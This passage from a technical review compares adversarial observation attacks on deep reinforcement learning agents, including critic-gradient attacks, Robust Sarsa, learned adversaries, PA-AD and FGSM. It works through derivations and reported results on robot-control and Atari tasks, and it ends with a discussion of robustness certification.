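These experiments show that an actor-only attack can reduce a navigation agent's reward by a fifth to two fifths. They don't include random noise or a critic attack, so they don't show whether using the critic would have made the attack stronger.

Schott and colleagues' design suits that question better. They attack the same SAC agents on HalfCheetah with RUA, FGM_C and FGM_QAC, all at L2 lengths up to 0.2, with three training seeds and 20 evaluation episodes per checkpoint. However, they aim to compare training methods. They report that the same method does well under all three attacks, but they do not rank the attacks.

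*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* contains the closest modern counterpart to the 2020 comparison. It tests SAC agents with uniform noise, MAD and the critic attack. It uses the same budgets for Hopper and Walker2D as Zhang and colleagues used for DDPG, but its budget for Ant is 0.15 instead of 0.2.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the three-way comparison. It compares its own attack with random noise, MAD and two critic attacks, one that raises the predicted safety cost and one that raises the predicted reward. Because MAD uses neither prediction, the comparison can test whether a critic helps an attacker cause safety violations, which can occur without any loss of reward.

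### Why the percentages do not carry over between papers

Papers use different budgets even for the same robot. For Walker2D, Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.05 in their DDPG experiments, while Qiaoben and colleagues set it to 0.15 for a PPO agent. The units also differ, because Zhang and colleagues measure ε in standard deviations, which depend on the agent whose episodes were used to calculate them. An agent that often falls passes through more varied postures and speeds, which would increase those standard deviations and allow larger errors in metres and radians for the same ε.

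The quality of the agent matters just as much. The DDPG agent on Ant earned 1,487 without an attack, and Qiaoben and colleagues' PPO agent earned 5,861. The percentage lost also depends on what an agent earns for doing very little. A walker that stands still for a full episode collects about 1,000 points for staying upright. An attack that only stopped forward movement would therefore remove 47 per cent of the DDPG walker's 1,870 points, but 78 per cent of the points of a walker that earns 4,620.

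The number of gradient steps can matter more than the attack's objective. *RoAd-RL* measures reward across attack budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divides the result by the unattacked level. For a SAC agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, one gradient step on the policy's loss left 97 per cent of the reward, and ten steps left 59 per cent. We therefore cannot tell which objective is better by comparing a one-step FGM_QAC result with a ten-step MAD result. On a motorway driving task, the same attacks did not reduce a SAC agent's reward.

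A weak agent can seem to gain from an attack. When attacked, the PPO agent in the spacecraft task scored between 128 and 147 per cent of its unattacked score. *RoAd-RL* attributes this to poor training, which left the agent flying so badly that small perturbations sometimes improved its landings.

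## When does the critic point the wrong way, and what do stronger attacks do instead?

The pendulum agent that kept all 1,000 of its points under the critic attack scored 92 when Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack with a different critic. The actor and the attack budget were the same, so the actor was already vulnerable, and the attack using the agent's own critic had missed the weakness. A critic can fail in this way because its gradient is wrong, because its gradient is almost zero at the actions the actor chooses, or because it values each action as though the attack were about to stop.

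### Accurate values, wrong slopes

The attack follows the critic's slopes, which can be wrong even when training has fitted its values closely. In the worked example, the true Q contains the term −(a − 0.5)², whose slope at a = 0.2 is 0.6. Suppose the learned critic adds an error of 0.01·sin(100a). Its values are never off by more than 0.01, which would hardly show in the training loss. But the error's slope is cos(100a), which ranges from −1 to 1. For about 30 per cent of the actions near 0.2, the combined slope has the wrong sign, so the attack moves the action towards its best value. Taking more, smaller steps doesn't help, because the error's ripple creates a false minimum every 0.06 or so where the search can stop.

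The critic's gradient is a poor guide when a small change in the action causes a large drop in Q without a matching drop in the real return, which Zhang and colleagues give as one of the critic attack's main drawbacks. They also object in principle to judging an actor by an attack that depends on one particular critic.

### Robust Sarsa

Their remedy is to train a new critic for the attack. The actor no longer changes, so an attacker can run the agent, record what happens and fit a fresh Q to the records. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action, and the initials of these five give the older algorithm Sarsa its name. Robust Sarsa minimises

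L = Σᵢ [ rᵢ + γQ(sᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]² + λ Σᵢ max over â in B(aᵢ) of [ Q(sᵢ, â) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]².

The first sum is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's forecast and the reward plus the next forecast. It resembles DDPG's loss, except that aᵢ′ is the action the agent actually took next. The second sum is a penalty that grows with the largest change in Q inside B(aᵢ), a small box around the recorded action (for example, 0.05 in each direction when actions run from 0 to 1). Finding that change exactly is hard, so the program minimises an upper bound on it, which it computes by replacing each non-linear unit of the network with simpler limits. The box starts at size zero and grows during training. The attack still uses the K-step formula, with the new Q in place of the old one.

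The penalty would suppress the ripple in the example, because a box of 0.05 on either side spans more than one full wave. But it also penalizes the real slope, which changes Q by about 0.03 over the same distance, slightly more than the ripple does. If λ is too large, the solution with the lowest loss is a Q that ignores the action, which leaves the attack no gradient to follow. The right λ differs between agents, so Zhang and colleagues tried several values and reported the critic that produced the lowest reward. A follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), gives the number of settings as 30 per agent.

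For the undefended DDPG agents, the average rewards over 50 episodes were as follows. The budgets are the same L∞ budgets as in the earlier comparison with random noise and MAD:

| Task | No attack | Agent's own critic | New critic, no penalty | New critic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1487 | 187 | 700 | 336 |
| Hopper | 3302 | 2504 | 1362 | 606 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 92 |
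| Reacher | −4.37 | −24.35 | −24.11 | −21.74 |
| Walker2D | 1870 | 1301 | 951 | 959 |

The pendulum is the most informative case because it has a single motor. Its ∇ₐQ is one number, so g is that number times the only row of J. Unless the number is exactly zero, the critic determines only whether the attack raises or lowers the force on the cart, which depends on the number's sign. A new critic without the penalty did no better than the old one, so replacing the critic was not enough. The penalised critic evidently gave the right sign often enough to bring the pendulum down.

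On Hopper, both changes helped. With the unpenalised critic, the standard deviation of reward across episodes was 1,468, larger than the average reward, which suggests that the attack greatly reduced reward in some episodes and had little effect in others. With the penalty, the standard deviation was 124, so the attack succeeded in almost every episode.

The penalty made no difference on Walker2D, with rewards of 951 and 959. Both new critics seem to have done more damage there than the agent's own, but the gap is only about one and a half standard errors. On Ant and Reacher, the agent's own critic beat Robust Sarsa by roughly three standard errors each time. This may be because DDPG adds noise to its actions while it learns, so its critic has trained on many different actions. A finished deterministic agent always takes the same action in a given state, so its records contain no direct evidence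 about other actions in that state. It would therefore make sense to add some noise to the agent's actions when fitting a new critic.

The method adds more against PPO agents, which have no Q to begin with:

| Task | No attack | Attack on V(ŝ) | New Q, no penalty | New Q with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 | 1799 | 2757 | 779 |
| Walker2D | 4620 | 4589 | 2225 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5271 | 5495 | 716 | 1036 |

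The Walker2D agent lost less than 1 per cent of its reward under the attack that uses V(ŝ) and 80 per cent under the one that uses Q(s, π(ŝ)) and the penalty. Part of the difference comes from replacing V with Q, which removes the misleading state term, and part comes from the penalty. On Humanoid, the penalty weakened the attack by about five standard errors. Across both tables, it helped in five of eight cases, clearly hurt in one or two, and made little difference in the rest.

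Zhang and colleagues also combined the new critic with MAD in a hybrid that minimises

αQ(s, π(ŝ)) − (1 − α) · (difference between the actions).

The hybrid produced the lowest rewards on Ant (142), Reacher (−27.87) and Walker2D (790). It did not reduce the reward on the pendulum, and on Hopper the agent still earned 2,056, compared with 606 under Robust Sarsa. The hybrid is identical to Robust Sarsa when α = 1, so this gap means the tested weights cannot have included α = 1 with the same critic. No single attack was strongest on all five tasks, so measuring an agent's robustness requires running several attacks and taking the lowest reward.

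### When the actor is already at the peak

Even an accurate, smooth critic can give the attacker almost no gradient to follow, because ∇ₐQ is zero when the actor's action is at a peak of Q inside the torque limits. The argument below is a derivation, not an experimental finding.

Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of Q with respect to the action, and Cᵢ the matrix of second derivatives of torque i with respect to the readings. For a small perturbation δ,

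Q(s, π(s + δ)) ≈ Q(s, π(s)) + ∇ₐQ · (Jδ) + ½(Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) + ½ Σᵢ (∂Q/∂aᵢ) δᵀCᵢδ.

At the peak, the terms that contain the slope of Q disappear, and the loss of value is approximately

½ δᵀMδ, where M = −JᵀHJ.

Under an L2 budget ε, the largest loss is ½ε²m, where m is the largest eigenvalue of M. The attacker causes this loss by shifting the readings along the matching eigenvector, in either direction. The loss depends on how sharply Q curves and how strongly the readings move the torques in the curved directions. A single gradient step uses neither H nor M. The loss also grows with the square of ε, so an agent that seems immune at a small ε may lose four times as much when ε doubles.

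To see this in numbers, move the peak of the worked example to the action that the actor already takes:

π(s) = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂, Q(s, a) = s₁ + 3s₂ − (a − 0.2)², s = (1, 1).

When the actor outputs 0.2, the critic's slope is zero, so FGM_QAC has no direction to follow. With J = (0.8, −0.6) and H = −2, M has eigenvalues 2 and 0. For ε = 0.1, the largest loss is ½ · 0.01 · 2 = 0.01. The attacker can cause this loss with either ŝ = (0.92, 1.06), which changes the action to 0.1, or ŝ = (1.08, 0.94), which changes it to 0.3. A small perturbation along (0.6, 0.8), the direction with eigenvalue 0, causes no loss.

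Real actors are rarely exactly at a peak, so some gradient usually remains, and normalisation scales it up to a full step. With one motor this hardly matters, since both directions do similar harm near a peak. With several motors it can waste most of the budget. Let π(s) = s and Q = −a₁² − 10a₂², and suppose that training has left the actor at (0.01, 0.0001) instead of the peak at (0, 0). Q curves ten times as sharply in a₂, but the actor's remaining error is almost all in a₁, so the gradient points there. Under an L2 budget of 0.1:

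| Attack | Q(s, π(ŝ)) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.0001 |
| One normalised step of 0.1 | −0.013 |
| Ten steps of 0.01, gradient recomputed | −0.073 |
| Best possible | −0.100 |

A single step achieves an eighth of the possible damage. Ten steps achieve almost three quarters, because once a₂ moves slightly off its peak, its slope grows ten times as fast and the later steps turn towards a₂. If a₂ had been exactly zero, no number of steps would have moved it. A small random perturbation before the first step prevents this. MAD needs the same fix because its gradient is zero at ŝ = s.

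An attacker could also look for the leading eigenvector of M by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by M, which automatic differentiation can do without building the matrix. This method fails on critics made of ReLU units, though, because they are piecewise linear and their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Such a critic peaks where flat faces meet, like the ridge of a roof. Its gradient changes abruptly from one face to the next, so it need not vanish near the peak, but it describes only the face the actor is on.

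The derivation suggests a second reason why a new critic can help. The actor was trained to maximize its own critic's value, so that critic's slope is small at π(s) even in states where π(s) is not actually the best action. A newly fitted critic may keep a useful slope there because the actor was not trained on it. This and the smoothing penalty could both have contributed to the pendulum and Hopper results, and the rewards alone are not enough to separate their effects.

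### Torques at their limits

Saturation weakens the gradient through J, not through ∇ₐQ. At a limit the best action need not be a peak. Q may still be rising when the torque reaches 1, so that reducing the torque would do real harm and ∂Q/∂a is large. But if the actor computes its torque as a = tanh(u), where u is the output of its last layer, the corresponding row of J is

(1 − a²) · ∂u/∂s.

At u = 3 the torque is 0.995 and the factor 1 − a² is about 0.01, so the torque contributes to g at about a hundredth of the strength it would have at u = 0. Suppose changing the readings within the budget can lower u by 2. Based on the gradient, the torque should fall by 0.02, but it falls by 0.23, from 0.995 to 0.762, which is almost twelve times as much. Meanwhile, an unsaturated motor that hardly matters can supply most of g and receive most of the perturbation. At u = 10, single-precision arithmetic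 rounds the saturated motor's torque to exactly 1, so its computed gradient is zero.

This is also a derivation, and it suggests that an attacker should backpropagate through u and skip the tanh, treating its derivative, 1 − a², as 1. Each motor's weight in the attack direction then depends on ∂Q/∂a and on how far the readings can move u. This direction is no longer the true gradient of Q, so the attacker should evaluate Q(s, π(ŝ)) with the tanh in place and keep the better of the two candidates.

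The opposite error can occur when the simulator, rather than the network, clips actions to their limits. If the actor outputs 1.4 and the robot applies 1, an attack that lowers the output to 1.2 changes nothing. The actor's Jacobian is not small in this case, so the attacker will spend budget on that motor unless the critic has learned to be flat beyond the limit.

### Adversaries that plan ahead

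Even a perfect ordinary critic estimates value as if the agent will receive true observations from the next step on. A critic that satisfied the attacked Bellman equation would avoid this error, but training it would require knowing the future attacks. In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues solve both problems together by training the attacker with reinforcement learning.

The method treats the frozen agent as part of the environment. The adversary is a second neural network, which receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation. At each step of training:

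1. The program adds the perturbation to s and clips the result to the budget, which gives ŝ.
2. The agent acts on ŝ, and the environment returns a reward r and a new true state.
3. The adversary receives −r as its own reward, and PPO adjusts its weights to increase the total.

Because the adversary learns from whole episodes, it can do slightly less damage now to do more later. Zhang and colleagues show this on a grid where an agent must reach a target and avoid traps. The agent's policy comes from an exact table, so it has no neural-network error, and the adversary can only report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The adversary still repeatedly leads the agent into a trap. Some of an agent's weakness therefore lies in the policy itself, and improving the critic or the gradient would not reveal all of it.

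Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, make the search smaller. Their attack, PA-AD, splits the work in two. A learned part, the director, looks at the state and names a target action â that would harm the agent in the long run. A second part, which needs no learning, searches within the budget for the reading that brings the actor closest to it, by minimising ‖π(ŝ) − â‖. The gradient of half the squared distance is

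Jᵀ(π(ŝ) − â),

so PA-AD follows the same path back through the actor as the critic attack, with a learned direction in place of ∇ₐQ. It resembles FGM_C with a purposeful target instead of a random one. Since it still depends on J, saturated torques can hinder it as well.

The director has fewer outputs to learn than an adversary that perturbs the readings directly. In Ant, which has 111 readings and eight torques, the director chooses eight numbers per step instead of 111. Sun and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, the best possible director yields the strongest possible adversary if the second part solves its search exactly.

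Both groups attacked undefended PPO agents with the same L∞ budgets and report the same baseline figures. The averages are over 50 episodes:

| Task | ε | No attack | Original critic attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 1464 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2D | 0.05 | 4472 | 3424 | 1336 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5761 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
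| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 4934 | 268 | −872 | −2580 |

The original critic attack had to use V(s) on these agents, so Robust Sarsa, which follows Jᵀ∇ₐQ with a suitable Q, is the fairer comparison for the learned adversary. Robust Sarsa removed between 70 and 95 per cent of the reward. The learned adversary removed about five percentage points more on Hopper and Walker2D, and the difference on Walker2D is only about two standard errors.

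On HalfCheetah and Ant, the robots stopped making progress under Robust Sarsa and collected a small positive reward, while the learned adversary made them run in the wrong direction, which earns a negative reward at every step. An attack that chooses each perturbation as though it were the last is unlikely to set up a sustained backward run, so this qualitative difference is the clearest sign in these results that planning matters. Errors in Robust Sarsa's Q, which is also an estimate, could also have contributed.

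PA-AD was the strongest attack on three of the four robots, and its lead was largest on Ant, which has by far the most readings. On HalfCheetah, the simpler adversary did more damage, by over five standard errors. PA-AD can provably reach the optimum, but a director with limited training may not find it.

Sun and colleagues also attacked deep Q-networks, which have their own Q-function but no separate actor, on Atari games. On Pong, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and an L∞ budget of 0.0002, the unattacked agent won by the maximum of 21 points. An attack that lowered Q reduced the score to 14, and PA-AD reduced it to −21, the worst possible. The adversary that perturbs the image directly, trained for as many steps as PA-AD, reduced the score only to 20 because it must learn thousands of outputs.

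### What the planning costs

FGM_QAC needs four passes through small networks and no preparation. Robust Sarsa needs a new critic, or 30 if the attacker tunes it as Zhang and colleagues did. To build their learned adversary, they trained between 100 and 200 networks per agent with different settings and reported the most damaging one. If each trained for 2 million steps, as the Walker2D agent did, a hundred would take 200 million steps, or about 18 days of simulated walking. That is feasible in a simulator but not on a physical robot that somebody is watching. Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD converges faster, runs in less time and depends less on its settings, but the attacker still has to train it against the running agent.

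Choosing the best of many attempts also makes each of these attacks look slightly stronger than it is. If all the adversaries for Walker2D were equally good, and the same 50 episodes were used both to choose the best one and to report its score, luck alone would lower that score by about 180 points. Luck would have a similar effect when choosing among 30 Robust Sarsa critics, so the comparison between the two attacks remains roughly fair. Effects of that size cannot explain the results on Ant.

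These attacks take more work, but they depend less on access to the victim's software. An attacker who has the actor but not the critic can fit a new Q-function to recorded episodes. Even without either network, an attacker can train the adversary of Zhang and colleagues by running the agent and observing its rewards.

### Two newer uses of value

*CIVA* uses the critic's gradient again but limits the attack to a small set of perturbation directions. The target is DreamerV3, an agent that receives 64 by 64 colour images, each containing 12,288 numbers, and keeps an internal summary of what it has seen. The attacker first runs an ordinary eight-step gradient attack on 600 images to lower the critic's estimate, and stores the perturbations. A singular value decomposition then extracts the 32 directions that account for most of their variation. During the real attack, the attacker optimises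 only the 32 coefficients for these directions, starting each frame from the previous frame's coefficients. The new perturbation uses three quarters of the old coefficients plus one quarter of the newly optimised ones.

With an L∞ budget of 24/255, the attack lowered the reward on a walking task from 952 to 704, or by 26 per cent. Changing parts of the method gave these results:

| Version | Loss of reward |
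|---|---|
| Full method | 26.1% |
| Without smoothing between frames | 26.8% |
| Critic's gradient on all pixels | 12.6% |
| 32 random directions | 6.9% |
| Directions from the predicted immediate reward | 4.8% |

The last row is consistent with the case for planning, because the attack did much worse when guided by a forecast of the next reward than by a forecast of the return. The advantage over the all-pixel attack is harder to interpret. Restricting the search cannot lower the best achievable value for a single frame, so the advantage must have another source. It may come from the agent's memory, since the restricted perturbations push it in similar directions for many frames. It may also come from the starting point, because each restricted search begins where the last one ended and so accumulates more than eight steps. The random directions are a weak baseline, because a random set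 of 32 in 12,288 dimensions typically captures only about 5 per cent of the gradient's length.

*CIVA* minimises the value of the perturbed image rather than the value of the resulting action in the true state, so its gradient includes the state term that a correct observation attack leaves out. It still did more harm than PA-AD, which removed 17 per cent, but each figure comes from five episodes. The paper describes the restricted search as about ten times faster per frame than the all-pixel search. However, the printed procedure computes the gradient for every pixel before reducing it to 32 numbers, so a saving that large is hard to explain.

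He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker value functions of its own. From a collection of attacked episodes they train Q(s, a, δ), which estimates how much long-term damage the perturbation δ leads to, and V(s, a), a baseline for the same situation. The difference, A = Q − V, is the perturbation's advantage. Estimates for unfamiliar perturbations can be far too high, so the method replaces A with

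A / (1 + λ|A|),

which leaves small advantages almost unchanged and can never exceed 1/λ. (This λ is unrelated to Robust Sarsa's.) A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then reads the recent states, actions and perturbations together with a high target advantage, and outputs the next perturbation. In training, the program passes each output through the victim's actor and compares the action with the desired one, so the actor Jacobian is again part of the calculation. During the attack itself a single forward pass is enough.

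On the Atari game Breakout, He and colleagues' attack, which plans ahead, lowered the scores of four kinds of agent from 356–427 points to 6–8. FGSM lowered them to 34–41, and on the DQN agent an earlier method that also plans ahead did as well as the new one (6.4 points against 6.6). PA-AD was weaker than FGSM, leaving 46–66 points, whereas Sun and colleagues found the reverse on other Atari agents with much smaller budgets. He and colleagues also attacked D4PG, a descendant of DDPG with a deterministic actor, on continuous control tasks, and report that their method was the most effective in the white-box setting. Neither comparison included an attack along the victim's own Jᵀ∇ₐQ, so it is unclear how much a sequence model adds to a well-fitted critic.

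## How does this differ from the fast gradient sign method on an image classifier?

FGSM and the critic attack both differentiate a loss with respect to the input and take a step along the gradient. They differ mainly in the loss. Every training image comes with a correct label, and FGSM raises the classifier's error against it. A robot's torques have no correct label, so the critic attack instead lowers a trained network's estimate of the return. The attacks that connect the two methods date from 2017 and first targeted agents with discrete actions.

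### The preferred action as a label

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang et al., 2017) applied FGSM to agents that play Atari games. Such an agent chooses from a short list of joystick moves, and its network can output a probability for each one, as a classifier does for each label. Nobody supplies the correct move for every frame, so the attack assumes that the agent plays well and uses its most probable action, a\*, as the label. The loss is −log π(a\* | ŝ), and a sign step that raises this loss makes a\* less probable.

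The attack needs an extra step for a deep Q-network (DQN), which has no action probabilities and takes the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to the image usually doesn't change which action that is, so the gradient is zero for almost every input. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values to probabilities with a softmax, but only to compute the attack.

The softmax largely determines where the attack pushes. If zⱼ is the network's score for action j and pⱼ its probability, the gradient of the loss is

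Σⱼ pⱼ (∇zⱼ − ∇z of a\*).

The gradient weights each alternative by its current probability, so the second most probable one usually has the most influence. In a DQN, this is the action with the second-highest Q-value, so choosing it loses less estimated return than any other mistake.

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on agents trained to play four games with DQN, TRPO or A3C (an actor-critic method). With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases, and the DQN agents were the most susceptible. Perturbations computed on one agent also harmed others trained on the same game, even with a different algorithm, though they did less damage. An attacker without the victim's weights could therefore train a substitute agent and use perturbations computed on it against the victim.

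### The worst action as a target

Pattanaik and colleagues objected that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely. For an example with three actions, take a car that approaches an obstacle and can brake, steer around it or accelerate, with Q-values of 10, 9 and 0. The table shows the policy's probabilities for the true observation and for three invented perturbations:

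| Observation | Brake | Steer | Accelerate | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 8.70 |
| Perturbation A | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 8.85 |
| Perturbation B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 4.95 |
| Perturbation C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 5.90 |

An attacker who wants to minimize the probability of braking chooses perturbation A. Under A, an agent that always takes its most probable action steers and loses only 1. An agent that samples its action from its policy does slightly better than without the attack, because it accelerates less often. Perturbation B reduces the probability of braking by less, but makes accelerating the most probable action.

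Pattanaik and colleagues instead take the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state, a_w, and minimise −log π(a_w | ŝ). This loss selects B. They prove that the observation that minimises it is the one that makes a_w most probable, which follows because the logarithm is an increasing function. The proof covers only the exact minimum, and a gradient step may end well short of it.

The worst-action loss can also mislead. If B lies outside the budget, only A and C remain, and the loss selects C because it makes accelerating four times as probable. An agent that always takes its most probable action still brakes under C and loses nothing, but it would have lost 1 under A.

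Pattanaik and colleagues guard against this by keeping a candidate observation only if the action it triggers has a lower Q-value in the true state. Their results suggest this test matters a lot. On the cart-pole and mountain-car tasks, random noise with the test did more damage than gradient descent on the worst-action loss without it. Their full attack beat that of Huang and colleagues, but part of its lead may come from the test, so the result does not show that the worst action is the better target.

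### Replacing the label with a value

Both losses look at the probability of a single action. An attacker who knows all the Q-values could instead minimise their average,

Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a),

which is the last column of the table. For an agent that draws its actions at random, this average ranks the three perturbations by the harm they do.

Continuous actions cannot be listed and summed over, but a deterministic actor puts all its probability on one action, π(ŝ), so the average Q-value over actions becomes Q(s, π(ŝ)). The critic attack lowers this quantity, using the critic where the image attack uses a label. Changing the preferred action to any other would be a poor goal because nearly every perturbation changes the torques a little, usually without consequence.

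The methods compare as follows:

| | FGSM on a classifier | FGSM on a discrete policy | Critic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Error against a given label | Error against the agent's preferred action | Learned estimate of return |
| Networks in the gradient | One | One | Two |
| Success | Changed label | Lost return | Lost return |
| Loss grades mistakes | Usually not | No | Yes |
| Mistake changes later inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
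| Attacker can time the attack | Not meaningful | Yes | Yes |

One forward pass is enough to show whether an attack on a classifier has worked, because a person has supplied the correct label. With an actor-critic agent, the critic's estimate may drop while the real return stays the same. The attacker has to run whole episodes to find out, and their rewards can vary widely even without an attack. Wu and colleagues note that an attack on an agent may need several steps to take effect. For instance, a false reading might make the walker place a foot badly and fall half a second later.

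An observation attack lowers the return by changing the agent's action. The attacker can compute exactly how a small change in the observation affects the action, because the gradient passes through the actor that the agent uses. To predict how the changed action affects the return, the attacker relies on the critic's estimate. An attack on an image classifier doesn't need this second step, because the label given to one image doesn't affect which image comes next.

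The losses also behave differently after successful training. As a classifier becomes more confident, the gradient of its loss shrinks but still points away from the correct label, so taking the sign still gives a full-size step in a useful direction. At a peak of Q, however, the gradient is zero, so the critic attack has no direction to follow.

### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who perturbs only a few frames is harder to detect, and in a game some frames matter much more than others. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used the agent's value estimate to pick the important frames. They attacked an A3C agent that plays Pong from 42 by 42 pixel images, and computed the perturbations using FGSM with the agent's preferred action as the label and ε = 0.001.

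They compared several schedules. Perturbing every tenth frame had little effect. Perturbing every frame but recomputing the perturbation only every tenth frame worked as well as the full attack, which suggests that a harmful direction stays harmful for several frames. In the third schedule, they perturbed a frame only if V(s), computed on the original image, was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This schedule perturbed about 120 frames per episode and was much more effective than perturbing every tenth frame, which perturbed about 125.

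V(s) is a poor guide to the direction of an observation attack. It is more useful for timing the attack, because the attacker wants to know how much the agent could lose in its true state. But a high value does not mean that the next action matters. In Pong, for example, once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent will score whatever it does.

A DDPG or SAC critic offers a more direct signal. The difference

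Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π(ŝ))

is the predicted cost of the perturbation at this step, and the attacker can compute it with one more pass through each network. An attacker could act only when this cost exceeds a threshold. Kos and Song did not test such a rule, and their evidence for timing by value comes from one game and one learning algorithm.

### Does the number of inputs explain the damage?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of FGSM to two properties of image classifiers: they behave almost linearly, and they have a great many inputs. For a linear model with weights w₁ to wₙ, a sign step changes the output by

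ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. No single input moves by more than ε, yet the total grows with n. On a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, the sign step is the worst possible perturbation within the L∞ budget. With ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, while Hopper, the one-legged robot, has 11. If the average weight were the same in both networks, a sign step would change the image network's output about 13,700 times as much. But networks with many inputs usually begin training with smaller weights, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. With weights scaled this way, the change in output grows with √n, and the ratio falls to about 117.

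How much more a sign step changes the output than random noise does is independent of the size of the weights. Suppose all the weights are equally large and noise moves each input up or down by ε at random. The effects mostly cancel, so the output typically changes by εm√n. A sign step changes it √n times as much, which is 388 times for the image and 3.3 times for Hopper. Noise should therefore do almost no harm to an image network compared with an attack, but its effect should be much closer to an attack's when the input is a short state vector.

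The Pong results fit this prediction. Kos and Song's frames have 1,764 pixels, so a sign step should have the same effect as random noise about 42 times larger. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm and noise of up to 0.05 did severe harm, while FGSM succeeded at 0.001, so the noise had to be at least 20 times larger. The match is rough because they tried only a few levels and their noise always made pixels brighter.

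The number of inputs does not, however, predict which agents are fragile. In the DDPG experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the strongest attack removed 91 per cent of the reward of the pendulum agent, which has four inputs, and 90 per cent of the reward of the Ant agent, which has 111. The attack budgets were similar, at 0.3 standard deviations for the pendulum and 0.2 for Ant. In *RoAd-RL*, the SAC agent that lands a spacecraft has eight inputs and lost about 40 per cent of its reward to a ten-step attack, while the motorway agent has 25 inputs and lost none.

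Something else must make the small agents vulnerable, and part of it may be that errors add up over time. An image attack combines many tiny changes in one input, whereas an attack on Hopper can combine the effects of false readings over hundreds of steps. The task also matters, since a robot balancing on one leg can recover from fewer mistakes than a car on an open road.

The evidence better supports the linear half of the explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that radial basis function networks, which respond locally and very non-linearly, resist such attacks. Pattanaik and colleagues later found that Q-learning agents built from these functions lost less reward than deep networks on cart-pole and mountain car. Cart-pole has only four inputs and mountain car has two, so a large number of inputs cannot explain the deep networks' weakness there.

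### What "imperceptible" means for sensor readings

A state vector has fewer inputs than an image, so an attack has fewer small changes to add up, and attackers use larger budgets. Zhang and colleagues let each pixel of an Atari game change by 1/255 of the full brightness range, but let each reading of a robot change by between 0.05 and 1.5 standard deviations, depending on the task. If a reading follows a normal distribution, their Hopper budget of 0.075 standard deviations can move it from the median to the 53rd percentile, and their Reacher budget of 1.5 can move it to the 93rd.

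For images, "imperceptible" has a fairly clear meaning. Goodfellow and colleagues tie it to the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to them. The perturbations of 0.001 in the Atari experiments are even smaller, and converting the image back to 8 bits removes them. An attacker could not store them in an ordinary image file and would have to change the pixel values just before they enter the network.

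Human eyesight can't be used to judge whether a perturbation is noticeable in Hopper, because people don't watch its 11 sensor readings, which update 125 times a second. An engineer could instead compare the perturbation with each sensor's accuracy, or ask whether a monitoring program would detect it. Such a program might check that each joint's reported speed matches the change in its reported angle. Limiting each reading separately doesn't preserve that relation, so an attack can stay within the limits and still produce inconsistent readings.

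Image attacks can also be visible. Huang and colleagues tried an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes to ε times the number of inputs. Their agents receive four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so at ε = 0.001 the attacker can turn about 28 of these from black to white. On Pong, one such attack added a false ball below the real one, which a person would see. For a given ε, the L1 attacks reduced scores more than the L∞ and L2 attacks did. On Hopper, the same rule at ε = 0.075 would allow a total change of 0.825 standard deviations, too little to move even one reading by a full standard deviation.

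### What a proof can guarantee

A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the result, which a failed attack does not prove. The usual method starts with the range from s − ε to s + ε for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every output the network could produce. If the lowest score in the correct label's range is higher than the highest score in every other label's range, the classifier is certified on that image.

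Zhang and colleagues apply the same test to DQN agents. For every action a other than the preferred a\*, they compute an upper limit on

Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)

over all permitted ŝ. If none of these limits is above zero, the agent's action cannot change. With a budget of 1/255, the test certified no actions at all for ordinary DQN agents on four Atari games. For agents trained to keep these limits low, it certified every action on Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent on BankHeist and 47.5 per cent on RoadRunner. Another Pong agent kept its perfect score of 21 under a ten-step attack, yet none of its actions passed the test.

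If every action in an episode is certified, the return is too, because the attacker cannot change what happens. This holds only for the starting conditions tested, just as a classifier's certificates cover only the images tested. If n steps lack a certificate and m actions are possible at each, finding the worst return would require simulating about mⁿ episodes. (Zhang and colleagues print this as nᵐ.) At RoadRunner's rate, 525 steps of a 1,000-step episode would lack a certificate, so even two possible actions at each would require about 10¹⁵⁸ simulations.

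A continuous action cannot have a certificate of this kind because almost any change in the readings changes the torques slightly. Nor would an engineer want one, since a robot that ignored small changes in its tilt would fall over. What one can compute is a limit on the size of the change,

U ≥ max over permitted ŝ of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖.

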